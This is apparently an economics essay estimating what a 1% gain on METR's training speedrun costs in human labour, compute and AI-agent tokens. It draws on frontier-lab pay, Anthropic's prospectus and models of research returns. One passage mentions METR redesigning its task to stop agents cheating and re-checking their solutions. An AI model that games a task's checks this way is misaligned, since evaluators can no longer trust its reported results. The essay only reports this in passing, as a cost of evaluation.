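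The wages alone come to about $530 an hour, or $8,500 for each 1%. They may include one-off bonuses that OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff in August 2025, a few of which were worth millions. Awards that large can raise the average for a group of only 110 people, who may not all have been researchers. Still, $150 an hour is far below what OpenAI pays.

Eastmoney also reports that average pay more than doubled in a year. If a laboratory's pay doubles, the dollar cost of a 1% improvement doubles too, even though the research takes no longer. A comparison over several years therefore has to use a fixed hourly price, or a rise in salaries will look like a fall in human productivity.

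A fully loaded price combines all these items. METR's junior researcher costs $211 an hour in salary and benefits. A further $150,000 a year in equity and $50,000 in overhead, spread over 1,860 hours of work, would add about $108, for a total of roughly $320 an hour. Each 1% would then cost about $5,100, twice METR's figure. The equity and overhead are assumptions, but neither seems high compared with the OpenAI figures.

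### Valuing shares that have risen

An analyst can value an employee's shares at their price when the company granted them, when they vested (when the employee earned the right to keep them) or today. The choice matters a great deal when a company is growing as fast as Anthropic, which filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that in June 2025 Anthropic granted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, 1,717,000 restricted stock units (shares promised over time if certain conditions hold). The grant was worth $9.26 million at $5.39 a share, and $30.3 million by the end of the year, when the price was $17.66. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic bought back shares at $25.91 in April 2026. The units would be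 worth about $44 million at that price, and $127 million at the $74 listing price assumed in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

A chief executive's pay is a poor guide to a researcher's, but the same share price applies to the stock each receives. Suppose a researcher with a $300,000 salary was granted $400,000 of stock at the June 2025 price, to be earned over four years. The stock adds $100,000 a year to the salary at its grant value.

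| Share price used | Stock per year | Total pay per hour | Cost of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.39 (grant, June 2025) | $100,000 | $200 | $3,200 |
| $17.66 (end of 2025) | $327,000 | $314 | $5,000 |
| $25.91 (buyback, April 2026) | $480,000 | $390 | $6,200 |
| $74 (assumed listing price) | $1,372,000 | $836 | $13,400 |

The grant value is the best measure of what the employer agreed to pay. Any later rise in the shares' value is an investment return, which the researcher could also have earned by taking cash and buying the shares, if Anthropic had been willing to sell them. An analyst who wants the cost of the work when the researcher did it should use the price at vesting, because the company could have sold those shares to an investor instead. For work done in late 2025, that means roughly the $17.66 rather than the $74, which includes gains from long after the work.

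Today's share price is appropriate for valuing today's work, but only when multiplied by the number of shares a company would grant today. A company that offers a new researcher $100,000 of stock a year would grant about 18,500 shares at $5.39 each, but only about 1,350 at $74. Multiplying the old number of shares by the new price therefore overstates the cost of a new researcher. The result does indicate what a rival might have to offer to hire the existing researcher, who would lose any unvested shares by leaving.

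Even the grant value is uncertain. In the same month as the stock units, Amodei received options to buy shares at $2.38 each. Companies usually set this exercise price near their estimate of a share's value at the time, but $2.38 is less than half of $5.39. Valuing the grant at the exercise price would give about $4 million instead of $9 million.

Dividing a company's outstanding equity by its headcount gives a worse estimate. IBTimes UK put the paper gain on all of Anthropic's outstanding options at $98.2 billion in June 2026. That is $18.5 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, but the gain reflects several years of work and a huge rise in the share price. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most current employees joined too late to receive the cheapest options.

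Reported expenses can also mislead in the opposite direction. As NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains, Anthropic had not yet recorded any expense for its restricted stock units, because they also depended on the listing. It reported $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for the first half of 2026. If the listing had happened on 30 June, it would have immediately recorded another $2.9 billion for the units. An hourly figure based on the reported expense would have left these units out.

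### Average pay or the pay of the next hire

A laboratory that wants more research has to pay whatever the next researcher asks, which may be far above average pay. In the summer of 2025, according to NDTV Profit, Meta offered some senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, and OpenAI responded with the August bonuses.

These bonuses are part of the cost of hiring in such a market. For example, a laboratory with 50 researchers on $1 million a year each might have to pay $2 million to attract one more, and then raise everyone else's pay by $100,000 to stop them leaving. Average pay would rise to about $1.1 million, but the additional researcher would cost the laboratory $7 million a year.

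Which price to use depends on the size of the project. A laboratory that wants another 1% on the speedrun would take two days from someone already on the payroll rather than hire a researcher for 16 hours. The relevant price is that person's pay, or the value of what they would have produced on another project in those two days, if that is higher. The price of the next hire matters when a laboratory is deciding whether to add 50 researchers or spend the same money on agents. In that case, an estimate based on average pay would underestimate the cost of the researchers.

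### Paid hours or research hours

In its interviews, METR counted hours spent on particular records. But employees are also paid for meetings, email, interviewing job candidates and waiting for approval. If a researcher earning $300,000 a year spends 1,200 of 2,000 paid hours on research, each hour of research costs $250, and 16 hours cost $4,000.

Long working weeks lower the price of an hour. Someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks puts in 3,000 hours, which reduces the price to $100 an hour and the cost of 1% to $1,600. Salaried researchers don't usually receive overtime pay, so a laboratory whose staff work evenings pays less per hour than an estimate based on standard hours would give.

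The price has to match the way the analyst counted the hours. An analyst can count background thinking and price it at $150 an hour, or leave it out and set a higher price for each hour of direct work. Counting background thinking and also raising the price to cover it would count the same time twice.

### The people who did the work or the people a laboratory would hire

Many of the speedrun's contributors probably couldn't have earned $150 an hour at the time, while some could now earn much more because of their records. METR uses a single market wage, so it doesn't have to price each person's time separately.

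But it pairs a junior researcher's wage with hours that come largely from two prolific contributors who knew the code well. A new employee would probably take longer on the same work.

Kwa and colleagues gave issues from one of METR's code repositories to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions received full marks. At $150 an hour, the maintainer's fix cost $12.50 and the contractor's about $200. The contractor would have had to charge about $9 an hour to match the maintainer's cost.

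The contractors were skilled professionals who mainly lacked familiarity with the code, so a wage doesn't capture the difference. For the speedrun, an analyst could pair the 16 hours with an experienced specialist's pay, or pair METR's $150 an hour with the longer time a junior researcher would need. If the specialist earned $600,000 a year, or the junior researcher took 32 hours, 1% would cost $4,800. METR combines a specialist's hours with a beginner's salary, which gives a lower estimate than either method and is probably too low.

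### What unpaid work costs

Volunteers' time isn't free, since they give up other work or leisure. A price of zero would also imply that a laboratory could have as much of this research as it wanted, but the supply is limited to the hours a few dozen enthusiasts choose to give.

But a market wage may overstate what those enthusiasts would need to be paid. One of METR's interviewees had spent about $3,000 of his own money on GPUs over 18 records, so he evidently required no payment for the hours he chose to give. He would presumably want a salary, though, to work full-time on a problem somebody else chose.

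Scientists in paid jobs also accept less money for work they like. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral positions and had several job offers. He compared the offers made to each biologist, because comparing different scientists can hide the trade-off, since the most able tend to get both more money and more freedom. He found that employers who let their researchers publish and take part in open science offered lower pay.

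Speedrun contributors have an extreme form of this freedom, since they choose their own problems, publish everything and get public credit. If researchers would accept 20% less for such conditions, METR's $150 an hour would become $120, and each 1% would cost about $1,900. A frontier laboratory that keeps its methods secret can't expect this discount and may have to pay extra. Stern's evidence comes from biologists two decades ago, so it supports the direction of the adjustment better than its size.

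Economists who estimate the value of free software usually avoid asking what volunteers would accept. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), estimated the *replacement cost* of widely used open-source programs, which is the cost of paying programmers to write them again. They derived the labour from the amount of code and priced it at market wages, which gave about $4.15 billion. The estimate doesn't depend on what the original programmers earned, if anything.

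METR's estimate is also a replacement cost. The amount of code would be a poor measure of labour for the speedrun, though, because it would price the Yale students' 15-line record at almost nothing. The contest's cost to its participants is the value of what each gave up, less what they would have paid for the enjoyment, and could be well below $250,000.

### The range for 1%

METR's bootstrap gives an interval of 10.7 to 26.2 hours for each 1%. The table below shows both ends of that interval and the central estimate multiplied by four hourly prices. The lowest price is METR's rate with a 20% discount for attractive work, and the highest is the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

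| Price per hour | 10.7 hours | 16 hours | 26.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 (discounted) | $1,300 | $1,900 | $3,100 |
| $150 (junior salary) | $1,600 | $2,400 | $3,900 |
| $320 (junior, fully loaded) | $3,400 | $5,100 | $8,400 |
| $1,560 (highly paid) | $16,700 | $25,000 | $40,900 |

The cost of 1% ranges from about $1,300 to about $41,000, a factor of roughly 32. The hourly price varies by a factor of 13 and the hours by a factor of about 2.4, so recording hours more accurately would not narrow the range much unless the analyst also decided whose time to price. For the whole contest, 1,650 hours would cost about $530,000 at the fully loaded rate and $2.6 million at the highest rate.

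Only the hours have a statistical interval, and the prices are choices about what to measure, so this range isn't a 95% interval. The fully loaded row is the most suitable for a laboratory that would assign the work to a junior employee, and its central figure is about twice METR's $2,500.

The $41,000 figure is also less plausible than it looks in the table, because it assumes that the most expensive researchers work at the slowest estimated speed. Laboratories presumably pay more for people who find improvements faster, or who find ones that others would miss. But they would have to be remarkably fast for speed alone to make up for the difference in pay. At $1,560 an hour, a researcher would need to find each 1% improvement in about an hour and a half to cost no more than METR's estimate.

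## Adding compute and AI tools to the bill

A comparison between people and an agent is fair only if it counts the same kinds of cost for both. Wages and model fees are the obvious costs, but researchers also run experiments and use AI models, and agents need people to check their work. Five kinds of cost can appear on both sides.

| Cost | For people | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | GPU time for testing ideas | GPU time for testing ideas |
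| Inference | The AI assistants a researcher uses | The tokens (pieces of text) the agent reads and writes |
| Idle machines | GPUs reserved overnight or during meetings | GPUs reserved while the model writes code |
| Software | Licences and tools for running experiments | The harness, meaning the program that lets the model use tools |
| Supervision | Managers and code review | Instructions, corrections and checking |

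METR departs from this rule by leaving GPU time out of its human cost rate while charging its agents for experiments, which make up most of their bills. If an agent spends $5,000, 80% of it on experiments, then $4,000 of its bill goes to a type of spending that the human estimate leaves out.

To make the two bills comparable, it is better to add the GPU time used for experiments to the human's bill than to remove it from the agent's. Removing it would cut the agent's bill to $1,000, but GPU time is a real cost, and leaving it out would favour an agent that runs hundreds of wasteful experiments.

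### What the contributors spent on GPUs

The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One of them, who had tracked his spending closely, spent $3,000 on 18 records, or roughly $170 per record. The average record in the interviews took about 24 hours, or $3,550 of labour, so GPU time would add only about 5% to the labour cost.

The other contributor had set 8 records, so his GPU time cost roughly $375–500 per record, or 11–14% of the labour cost. Prime Intellect paid for most of this, covering more than $3,000 of his computing. The six records gained an average of 1.6%, so GPU time cost between $100 and $310 per 1% gain. Adding it would raise METR's $2,500 to between $2,600 and $2,800, a much smaller change than most of the adjustments to the hourly wage.

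The amounts are low because the model is small and contributors mostly used a full eight-GPU machine only for the final runs. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, a GPU that ran throughout the 24 hours would cost $72.

The first contributor's $3,000 leaves out his free use of an A100, an older type of GPU, through Google Colab. Including it would change the result little, since even 500 hours at an assumed $1.50 each would add only about $40 per record.

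A laboratory's own staff might use much more GPU time than this. The contributor who paid for his own GPUs ran most experiments one after another to save money, while METR's agents had continuous access to 32 GPUs, which METR thinks led them to experiment inefficiently. An employee with the same access would probably run more experiments too, and might need fewer hours. An estimate should therefore take hours and GPU spending from the same people, rather than combine the volunteers' low GPU spending with the shorter hours of someone who has a large cluster.

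### When experiments are expensive

Leaving out GPU time would seriously understate the cost of research on frontier models. METR points out that a laboratory may not know how well a new pretraining method works at frontier scale until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours designing a change, at a cost of $6,000, and testing it takes 1,000 GPUs for a week. That is 168,000 GPU-hours, or $504,000 at $3 an hour. An estimate based only on labour would be too low by a factor of 85. The choice of wage would matter much less here than it does for the speedrun, since doubling it would raise the total by about 1%.

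Expensive experiments also reduce the cost advantage of a cheap agent. If an agent could do the researcher's 40 hours of work for $600 of tokens, it would cost a tenth as much as the researcher, excluding the experiment. With the experiment included, the total would be $504,600 for the agent and $510,000 for the researcher, a saving of 1%. If the agent needed two such experiments to find an improvement that the researcher found with one, it would cost almost twice as much.

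In this kind of research, an analyst mainly needs to know how many experiments people and agents each require, and how large those experiments must be. A small test that reliably predicts the result of a large one can save far more money than cheaper labour can. METR expects some frontier research to have cheap tests of this sort, including small trials of pretraining methods and work on making models cheaper to run.

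### The price of a GPU hour

For anyone who rents compute, the right price is the rental price, which includes the provider's profit. An owner's hourly cost is one year's share of the purchase price, plus that year's electricity, building and maintenance costs, divided by the hours of use that year. For example, if a GPU and its share of a server cost $40,000, last four years and need $5,000 a year for power and space, the GPU costs $15,000 a year. That is $1.71 an hour if it runs constantly and $3.42 if it runs half the time.

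An owner's hourly cost calculated this way already includes idle time, so adding it again would count it twice. For rented GPUs, the analyst has to count every reserved hour, including idle ones. If a researcher reserves eight GPUs for a day at $3 per GPU-hour and uses them for a fifth of that time, the bill is $576, of which about $115 paid for experiments.

A laboratory that owns its GPUs also gives up whatever else they could have done. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons. According to OpenAI's September report, GPU time allocated to those models fell by 59.2% over the following week in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the freed time. A laboratory that can reassign GPUs this quickly should include the value of the displaced work in an experiment's cost, and that value may be higher than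 the rental price.

The same reasoning applies to free and sponsored machines. Google and Prime Intellect could have used or sold the GPU time they gave the speedrun contributors, and a laboratory can't plan on receiving such gifts. One contributor rented a "spot" GPU, which is cheaper because the provider can take it back at short notice. The simplest solution is to count GPU-hours for both the humans and the AI agents and multiply them by one market price, so that a good rental deal doesn't look like a difference in research ability.

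### The price of tokens

Software developers usually pay for a model by the token, through an interface called an API. The list price can differ greatly from what a user pays. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes the bill of Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI whose team of three ran about 100 coding agents. The agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, which cost $1.3 million at list prices.

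Steinberger said the cost would have been about $300,000 without a more expensive fast mode. A $200 monthly subscription provided roughly $5,000–6,000 of usage at API prices, so Tom's Hardware calculated that the slower usage would have taken about 60 subscriptions. Those would cost $12,000, less than a hundredth of the original bill. But the article reports that AI companies subsidise their subscriptions to attract users, so $12,000 may not cover the cost of running the machines.

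An outside laboratory that would buy tokens through the API should use the list price. An analyst can't easily use the developer's own cost instead because, as The Rundown AI notes, OpenAI's figures don't include what the company pays to run its researchers' agents.

Token prices also change much faster than wages. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index that stood above $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and at 99 cents on 5 September. At those prices, an agent run of a billion tokens would have cost more than $2,000 in June and $990 in September. Part of the fall could come from customers switching to cheaper models, in which case the cost of the same run on the same model would have fallen less. An analyst should therefore report the number of tokens, the model and the date as well as the dollar cost.

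### Supervision and software

People have to instruct agents and check their work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct. If an agent uses $200 of tokens on a task and a researcher spends two hours explaining it and checking the result, the task costs $500 at METR's wage.

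OpenAI says automated monitoring can use about 20% as much computing as the inference it checks, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report from Irtafax. At that rate, monitoring would raise a $1,000 inference bill to $1,200.

METR's $10,000 limit for each agent run covers model fees and GPU time but not its staff's work. The staff redesigned the task several times to stop agents cheating, and re-tested the agents' solutions afterwards. Some of this work was part of running an evaluation, but a laboratory that used agents for research would have to do similar work. The contest's maintainer also has to check human records, so an analyst should either include the cost of checking for both humans and agents or leave it out for both.

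Software is usually a fixed cost, so its cost per result depends on how much it is used. A harness that takes an engineer a month (160 hours) to build costs $24,000 at $150 an hour, which adds $4,000 to each run if there are six agent runs and $24 if there are a thousand. Human researchers build tools too. One speedrun contributor gradually built a platform for running experiments quickly, and the hours he reported for individual records may not include all of that work.

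### Researchers who use agents

By 2026, it was no longer realistic at the leading laboratories to compare an agent with a researcher working without AI. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, agents at Anthropic were working about six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, and 19 times as many in its research organisations. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. A laboratory that chooses one of these researchers over an autonomous agent has to pay for the researcher's agents as well as the salary.

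The bill for those agents has grown quickly. The figures below are daily usage per researcher at API list prices. The August figures come from OpenAI's September report, the September figures from TechRadar, and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | More than $600 | More than $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
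| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of a junior researcher's work costs $1,200. By October, the median researcher's agents cost twice that per day, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost 19 times the junior researcher's daily cost. But at the $1,560 an hour estimated earlier for OpenAI's British subsidiary, a day's work costs about $12,500, and the median agent bill is about a fifth of that.

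These figures also cover a broad group, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its data miss some of this group's usage. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes the company's related measure of agent running time as an average per calendar day. If the dollar figures are also averaged over calendar days, the median would be $3,360 per working day in a five-day week.

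A budget based on median usage would be too low, because a few people use far more than the rest. If 10% of researchers used at least $23,000 a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260, even if everybody else used nothing.

At $2,400 per eight-hour day, agents add $300 to the cost of each working hour, raising METR's $150 to $450. A 1% improvement that takes 16 hours would then cost $7,200, but the 16 hours is based on 2025 work, while the agent spending is for late 2026. A researcher with the newer tools should need fewer hours. To keep the cost of a 1% improvement at $2,400, the time would have to fall from 16 hours to 5 hours and 20 minutes.

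Leaving out the cost of AI tools probably made little difference for the speedrun. The investor Tunguz puts the median OpenAI researcher's usage at $14 a day in late March 2026, after contributors had set most of the records. Two days of work at that rate would add $28. Many programmers still spend little; Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI estimates the average cost of its coding agent at $100–200 per developer per month. But for a laboratory like OpenAI in October 2026, an estimate that included METR's wage but not the agents would miss two-thirds of the combined cost.

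### What staff would give up for their agents

An analyst can also estimate the value of coding agents from OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff. Based on the median answers, three months of coding agents was worth 40% of headcount or 30% of compute.

These answers reflect how much staff think two inputs contribute to a team's work relative to each other, whereas a wage is a market price. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents would be as useful as ten without them.

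This can be converted into a price. If a researcher costs w dollars a day, the agents are worth their cost as long as the smaller team is no more expensive than the full one. The highest worthwhile spending on agents, a dollars a day for each remaining researcher, satisfies

$$6(w + a) = 10w, \qquad a = \tfrac{2}{3}w$$

If a researcher cost $1,200 a day, as METR assumes, the agents would be worth $800 a day to each person who used them, a third of the October median at list prices. They would be worth $2,400 if a researcher cost $3,600 a day, or $450 an hour, and about $8,300 at the British subsidiary's average. The same survey answer can therefore make agents look overpriced or cheap, depending on which wage the analyst chooses.

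The compute answer can give a very different value. A team of ten might cost $12,000 a day in labour and use $100,000 a day of GPU time. Giving up 40% of the people would then save $4,800 a day, while giving up 30% of the compute would save $30,000. The respondents were presumably thinking about how their work would suffer, not about these sums, which many of them may not know.

Their answers probably also depend on the three-month limit. A team can postpone training new people or maintaining its software for three months, but not for several years. Staff who have reorganised their work around agents might also find losing them more disruptive than never having had them. "40% of headcount" doesn't specify which colleagues would go. If respondents imagined losing the least productive ones, they were offering less than 40% of the team's output.

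The survey asked about keeping or losing agents entirely, so its answers are a poor guide to how much to spend on them. A researcher might give up four colleagues to keep the first $500 of daily usage but none to keep the last $500. To set a budget, a laboratory would need to know how much its staff value a small increase or decrease in usage.

OpenAI also asked researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a 2024 model and the help of a mid-career engineer. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest model. If that engineer costs $1,200 a day, the preference suggests that the newest model is worth at least $1,200 a day more to them than the 2024 one. However, the researchers weren't spending their own money on either option.

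## Estimating research labour from a laboratory's budget

A laboratory's accounts include the failed projects and idle thinking that interviews and code miss, but also advertising, customer support and lawyers, so an analyst who starts from a budget mostly has to take things out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with operating costs, which exclude gains and losses on financing.
2. Remove sales, marketing and the cost of serving customers.
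3. Separate research compute from staff, and remove administrative and product staff.
4. Add any equity that employees have earned but the company has not yet recorded as a cost.
5. Divide by what one researcher costs for a year.

Economists usually calculate a laboratory's number of *effective researchers* by dividing its whole research budget, including compute, by the cost of one researcher. This counts $1 million of GPU time as much as $1 million of pay. If a laboratory spends $500 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers who cost $1 million each, it employs 100 researchers but has 600 effective researchers.

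### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's share prospectus is the best public source on a frontier laboratory's budget. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, has postponed its listing to next year. Outsiders must therefore estimate its budget from leaks and the accounts of subsidiaries such as the British one.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can convert into shares. An analyst who started from the net loss would wrongly count the effect of a rising share price as research spending.

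Anthropic spent $8.95 billion of the $17.0 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of that went to serving customers and how much to research.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs | $17.0 billion | Revenue plus operating loss, both reported |
| Serving paying customers | $2.4 billion | Reported |
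| Partner fees and marketing | $3.2 billion | Calculated from rounded margins |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.6 billion | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use of Claude | At least $5.9 billion | Press estimate |
| Everything else | $4.9–5.5 billion | Remainder |

The remainder is a range because the marketing figure may or may not include free access. American securities rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of half-year figures, though the annual figures are less detailed. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts 2025 compute at $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, which leaves $5.3 billion for everything else, including sales.

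The remainder also includes administrators, training data, offices and legal costs, so the share that went to research staff is a guess. If it was half, their pay was about $2.6 billion. This would include their part of the $2.2 billion of stock-based pay that Anthropic recorded for the half-year, but not the $2.9 billion of restricted stock units that it had yet to record. Some of those units were for earlier work, and some went to other staff. If $1 billion of them was for research staff's work in these six months, which is also a guess, research labour cost $3.6 billion, or 38% of the combined cost of research labour and compute.

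Labour's share would be 28% if a quarter of the remainder was research pay, and 45% if three-quarters was. The compute figure is also uncertain because Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, as Tom's Hardware notes.

The last step is to divide the annual cost of research labour by a wage. A cost of $3.6 billion in six months is $7.2 billion a year. At METR's salary of $300,000, that would pay for 24,000 researchers, more than four times the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. At $3.1 million, the average cost of an employee at OpenAI's British subsidiary, it would pay for about 2,300. The first answer is impossibly high because the spending includes equity and the wage doesn't.

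Such an estimate goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That implies costs of about $15 billion, of which about $5 billion was not compute. But companies often leave stock-based pay out of "adjusted" margins, so the $5 billion may omit a large part of labour costs.

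### How researchers estimated staff costs in 2024

Before any frontier laboratory had published a prospectus, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated staff costs from the contributor lists for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. For the first three, they assumed each contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the project, with a median of 20%. For Gemini Ultra, they set different workloads for different types of contributor.

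The pay figures came from two websites that collect salary data. The 90% ranges were $140,000 to $160,000 for salary and $35,000 to $490,000 for equity, and a multiplier of 1.25 to 1.4 on salary covered taxes and benefits. The median total was $330,000 a year, roughly $200,000 in salary and overhead and $130,000 in equity.

Staff compensation accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing these models when equity is included, and 19–33% when it is excluded.

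Pay has risen greatly since then. The median of $330,000 is about a tenth of average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025, although the two figures cover different groups of people.

Estimates of experiment compute have also changed. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which implies that the total was 10 times the compute of the final runs. It also cites similar ratios for Chinese companies from Denain and Wu, based on evidence from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai.

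The higher multiple alone would greatly reduce labour's share. If staff cost $40 million and compute $60 million with a multiple of 2, raising the multiple to 10 would increase compute to $300 million and cut labour's share from 40% to 12%. Higher pay would increase labour's share. The rough figure of 38% for Anthropic falls within the 2024 range, but this doesn't confirm the old estimate, because both parts of the budget have changed so much.

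### Why economists divide spending by wages

Research spending can rise because a laboratory does more research or because it pays more for the same research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) separates the two by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. It finds that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

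The division matters because extra government spending on research partly goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, as the economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998. Training new scientists takes years, so employers with more money mostly compete for the same people. The competition for AI researchers in the summer of 2025 fits this pattern, since a retention bonus adds to spending without adding a researcher.

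The choice of measure affects the estimated *return to research effort*, r, which compares the growth of efficiency, A, with the growth of research effort, R:

$$r = \frac{\ln(A_1/A_0)}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

Suppose a laboratory's research spending rises fourfold, wages double and the efficiency of its training methods doubles. Measuring effort by raw spending gives r = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. But the number of effective researchers only doubled, because each costs twice as much, so the better estimate is r = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1.

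This return, r, is the inverse of β, the rate at which progress gets harder in the Jones model, because effort has to grow β times as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. An r of 0.5 therefore means each doubling of efficiency quadruples the research effort needed for the next 1% gain. METR's estimate of β for the speedrun was close to zero, which would make r extremely large.

A constant pricing error does not affect r when the analyst divides the whole budget by a wage. If the assumed wage is half the true wage in both years, the estimated number of effective researchers is double the true number in both, but its growth rate is still correct. Similarly, METR would have found the same β for the speedrun at $320 an hour as at $150.

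A growing error does affect r. Suppose salaries stay the same while equity rises from 20% to 60% of total pay. Total pay then doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5 times salary. An analyst who looks only at salaries would see no change in wages and, in the example above, would estimate r at 0.5 instead of 1.

### When compute gets cheaper

Dividing the whole budget by a wage works best when researchers are most of the cost, or when other prices rise about as fast as wages. In AI, wages have risen while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index suits this combination. They subtract the average growth of input prices from the growth of spending, weighting each input's price growth by its share of spending.

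Suppose compute and labour cost $5 and $1 of every $6 a laboratory spends, and spending on each rises fourfold. If wages double and the price of compute halves, the laboratory gets twice as much labour but eight times as much compute. Its research effort grows by

$$2^{1/6} \times 8^{5/6} \approx 6.3$$

If efficiency doubles over the same period, r is ln 2 / ln 6.3, or about 0.38. The estimate was 0.5 using raw spending and 1 using effective researchers, so correcting for wages alone moves it in the wrong direction here.

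Anthropic's estimated r depends on how its spending is adjusted for prices. Its research and development costs rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year across the industry. Together, these figures give an r of 0.68 with no price adjustment. Average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary more than doubled. If the price of a researcher doubled at Anthropic, research effort rose 2.5-fold and r is 1.2. If overall prices instead fell by a fifth because compute got cheaper, research effort rose 6.25-fold and r is 0.6.

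None of these is a good estimate of Anthropic's actual return. The efficiency figure dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all of model development. The formula also assumes that efficiency and effort have both been growing at steady rates, but spending that has just risen fivefold may not have produced its full results yet.

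### Labour's share of the cost

The price of labour also affects forecasts that use *cost shares*. If an analyst estimates that a laboratory spends $5 on compute for every $1 on labour, labour's estimated share is 1/6, or 17%. If the analyst priced labour at half its true cost, the true ratio is 5 to 2 and labour's share is 2/7, or 29%.

Here, a constant error in labour's share does not cancel. In the example with cheaper compute, raising that share from 17% to 29% in both years would reduce the estimated growth of research effort from 6.3-fold to 5.4-fold and raise r from 0.38 to 0.41. The effect is small because labour remains the smaller part of the budget.

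The effect of labour's share is larger in a forecast of how much research would speed up if machines improved. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025, not the Charles Jones of the 1995 model) divides research tasks between people and machines, which include AI and any other research equipment. It shows that a small improvement in machine productivity speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of spending. A 1% improvement therefore speeds up progress by 0.83% if labour's share is 17%, and by 0.71% if it is 29%.

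For large improvements, the gap is much wider, because the tasks that people still perform limit overall progress. In Jones's model, the strength of this bottleneck depends on how easily more output on one task can make up for less on another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and machines take over no further tasks, his formulas imply that even infinitely productive machines could speed up progress by at most a factor of 1/s², where s is labour's current share of spending. This limit is 36 times the current rate if labour's share is 1/6, but about 12 times if it is 2/7. Pricing labour at half its true cost would therefore make the largest possible acceleration look about three times as large as it is.

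### When a share can stand for an elasticity

Forecasters want to know how much more research a laboratory would do with 1% more researchers. This quantity, the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour, is difficult to measure directly, so they often use labour's share of the laboratory's costs instead.

A laboratory trying to get as much research as possible for its money will divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on labour. If one added more, the laboratory would move money towards it. When labour is 17% of the budget, 1% more labour costs 0.17% of the budget. If increasing every input by 1% produces 1% more research effort, the extra labour adds about 0.17%.

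This requires the laboratory to choose its inputs well, buy as much of each as it wants at the going price, and get proportional returns when it expands them all together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even when a laboratory chooses badly, its cost shares still reflect how valuable it believes each input is.

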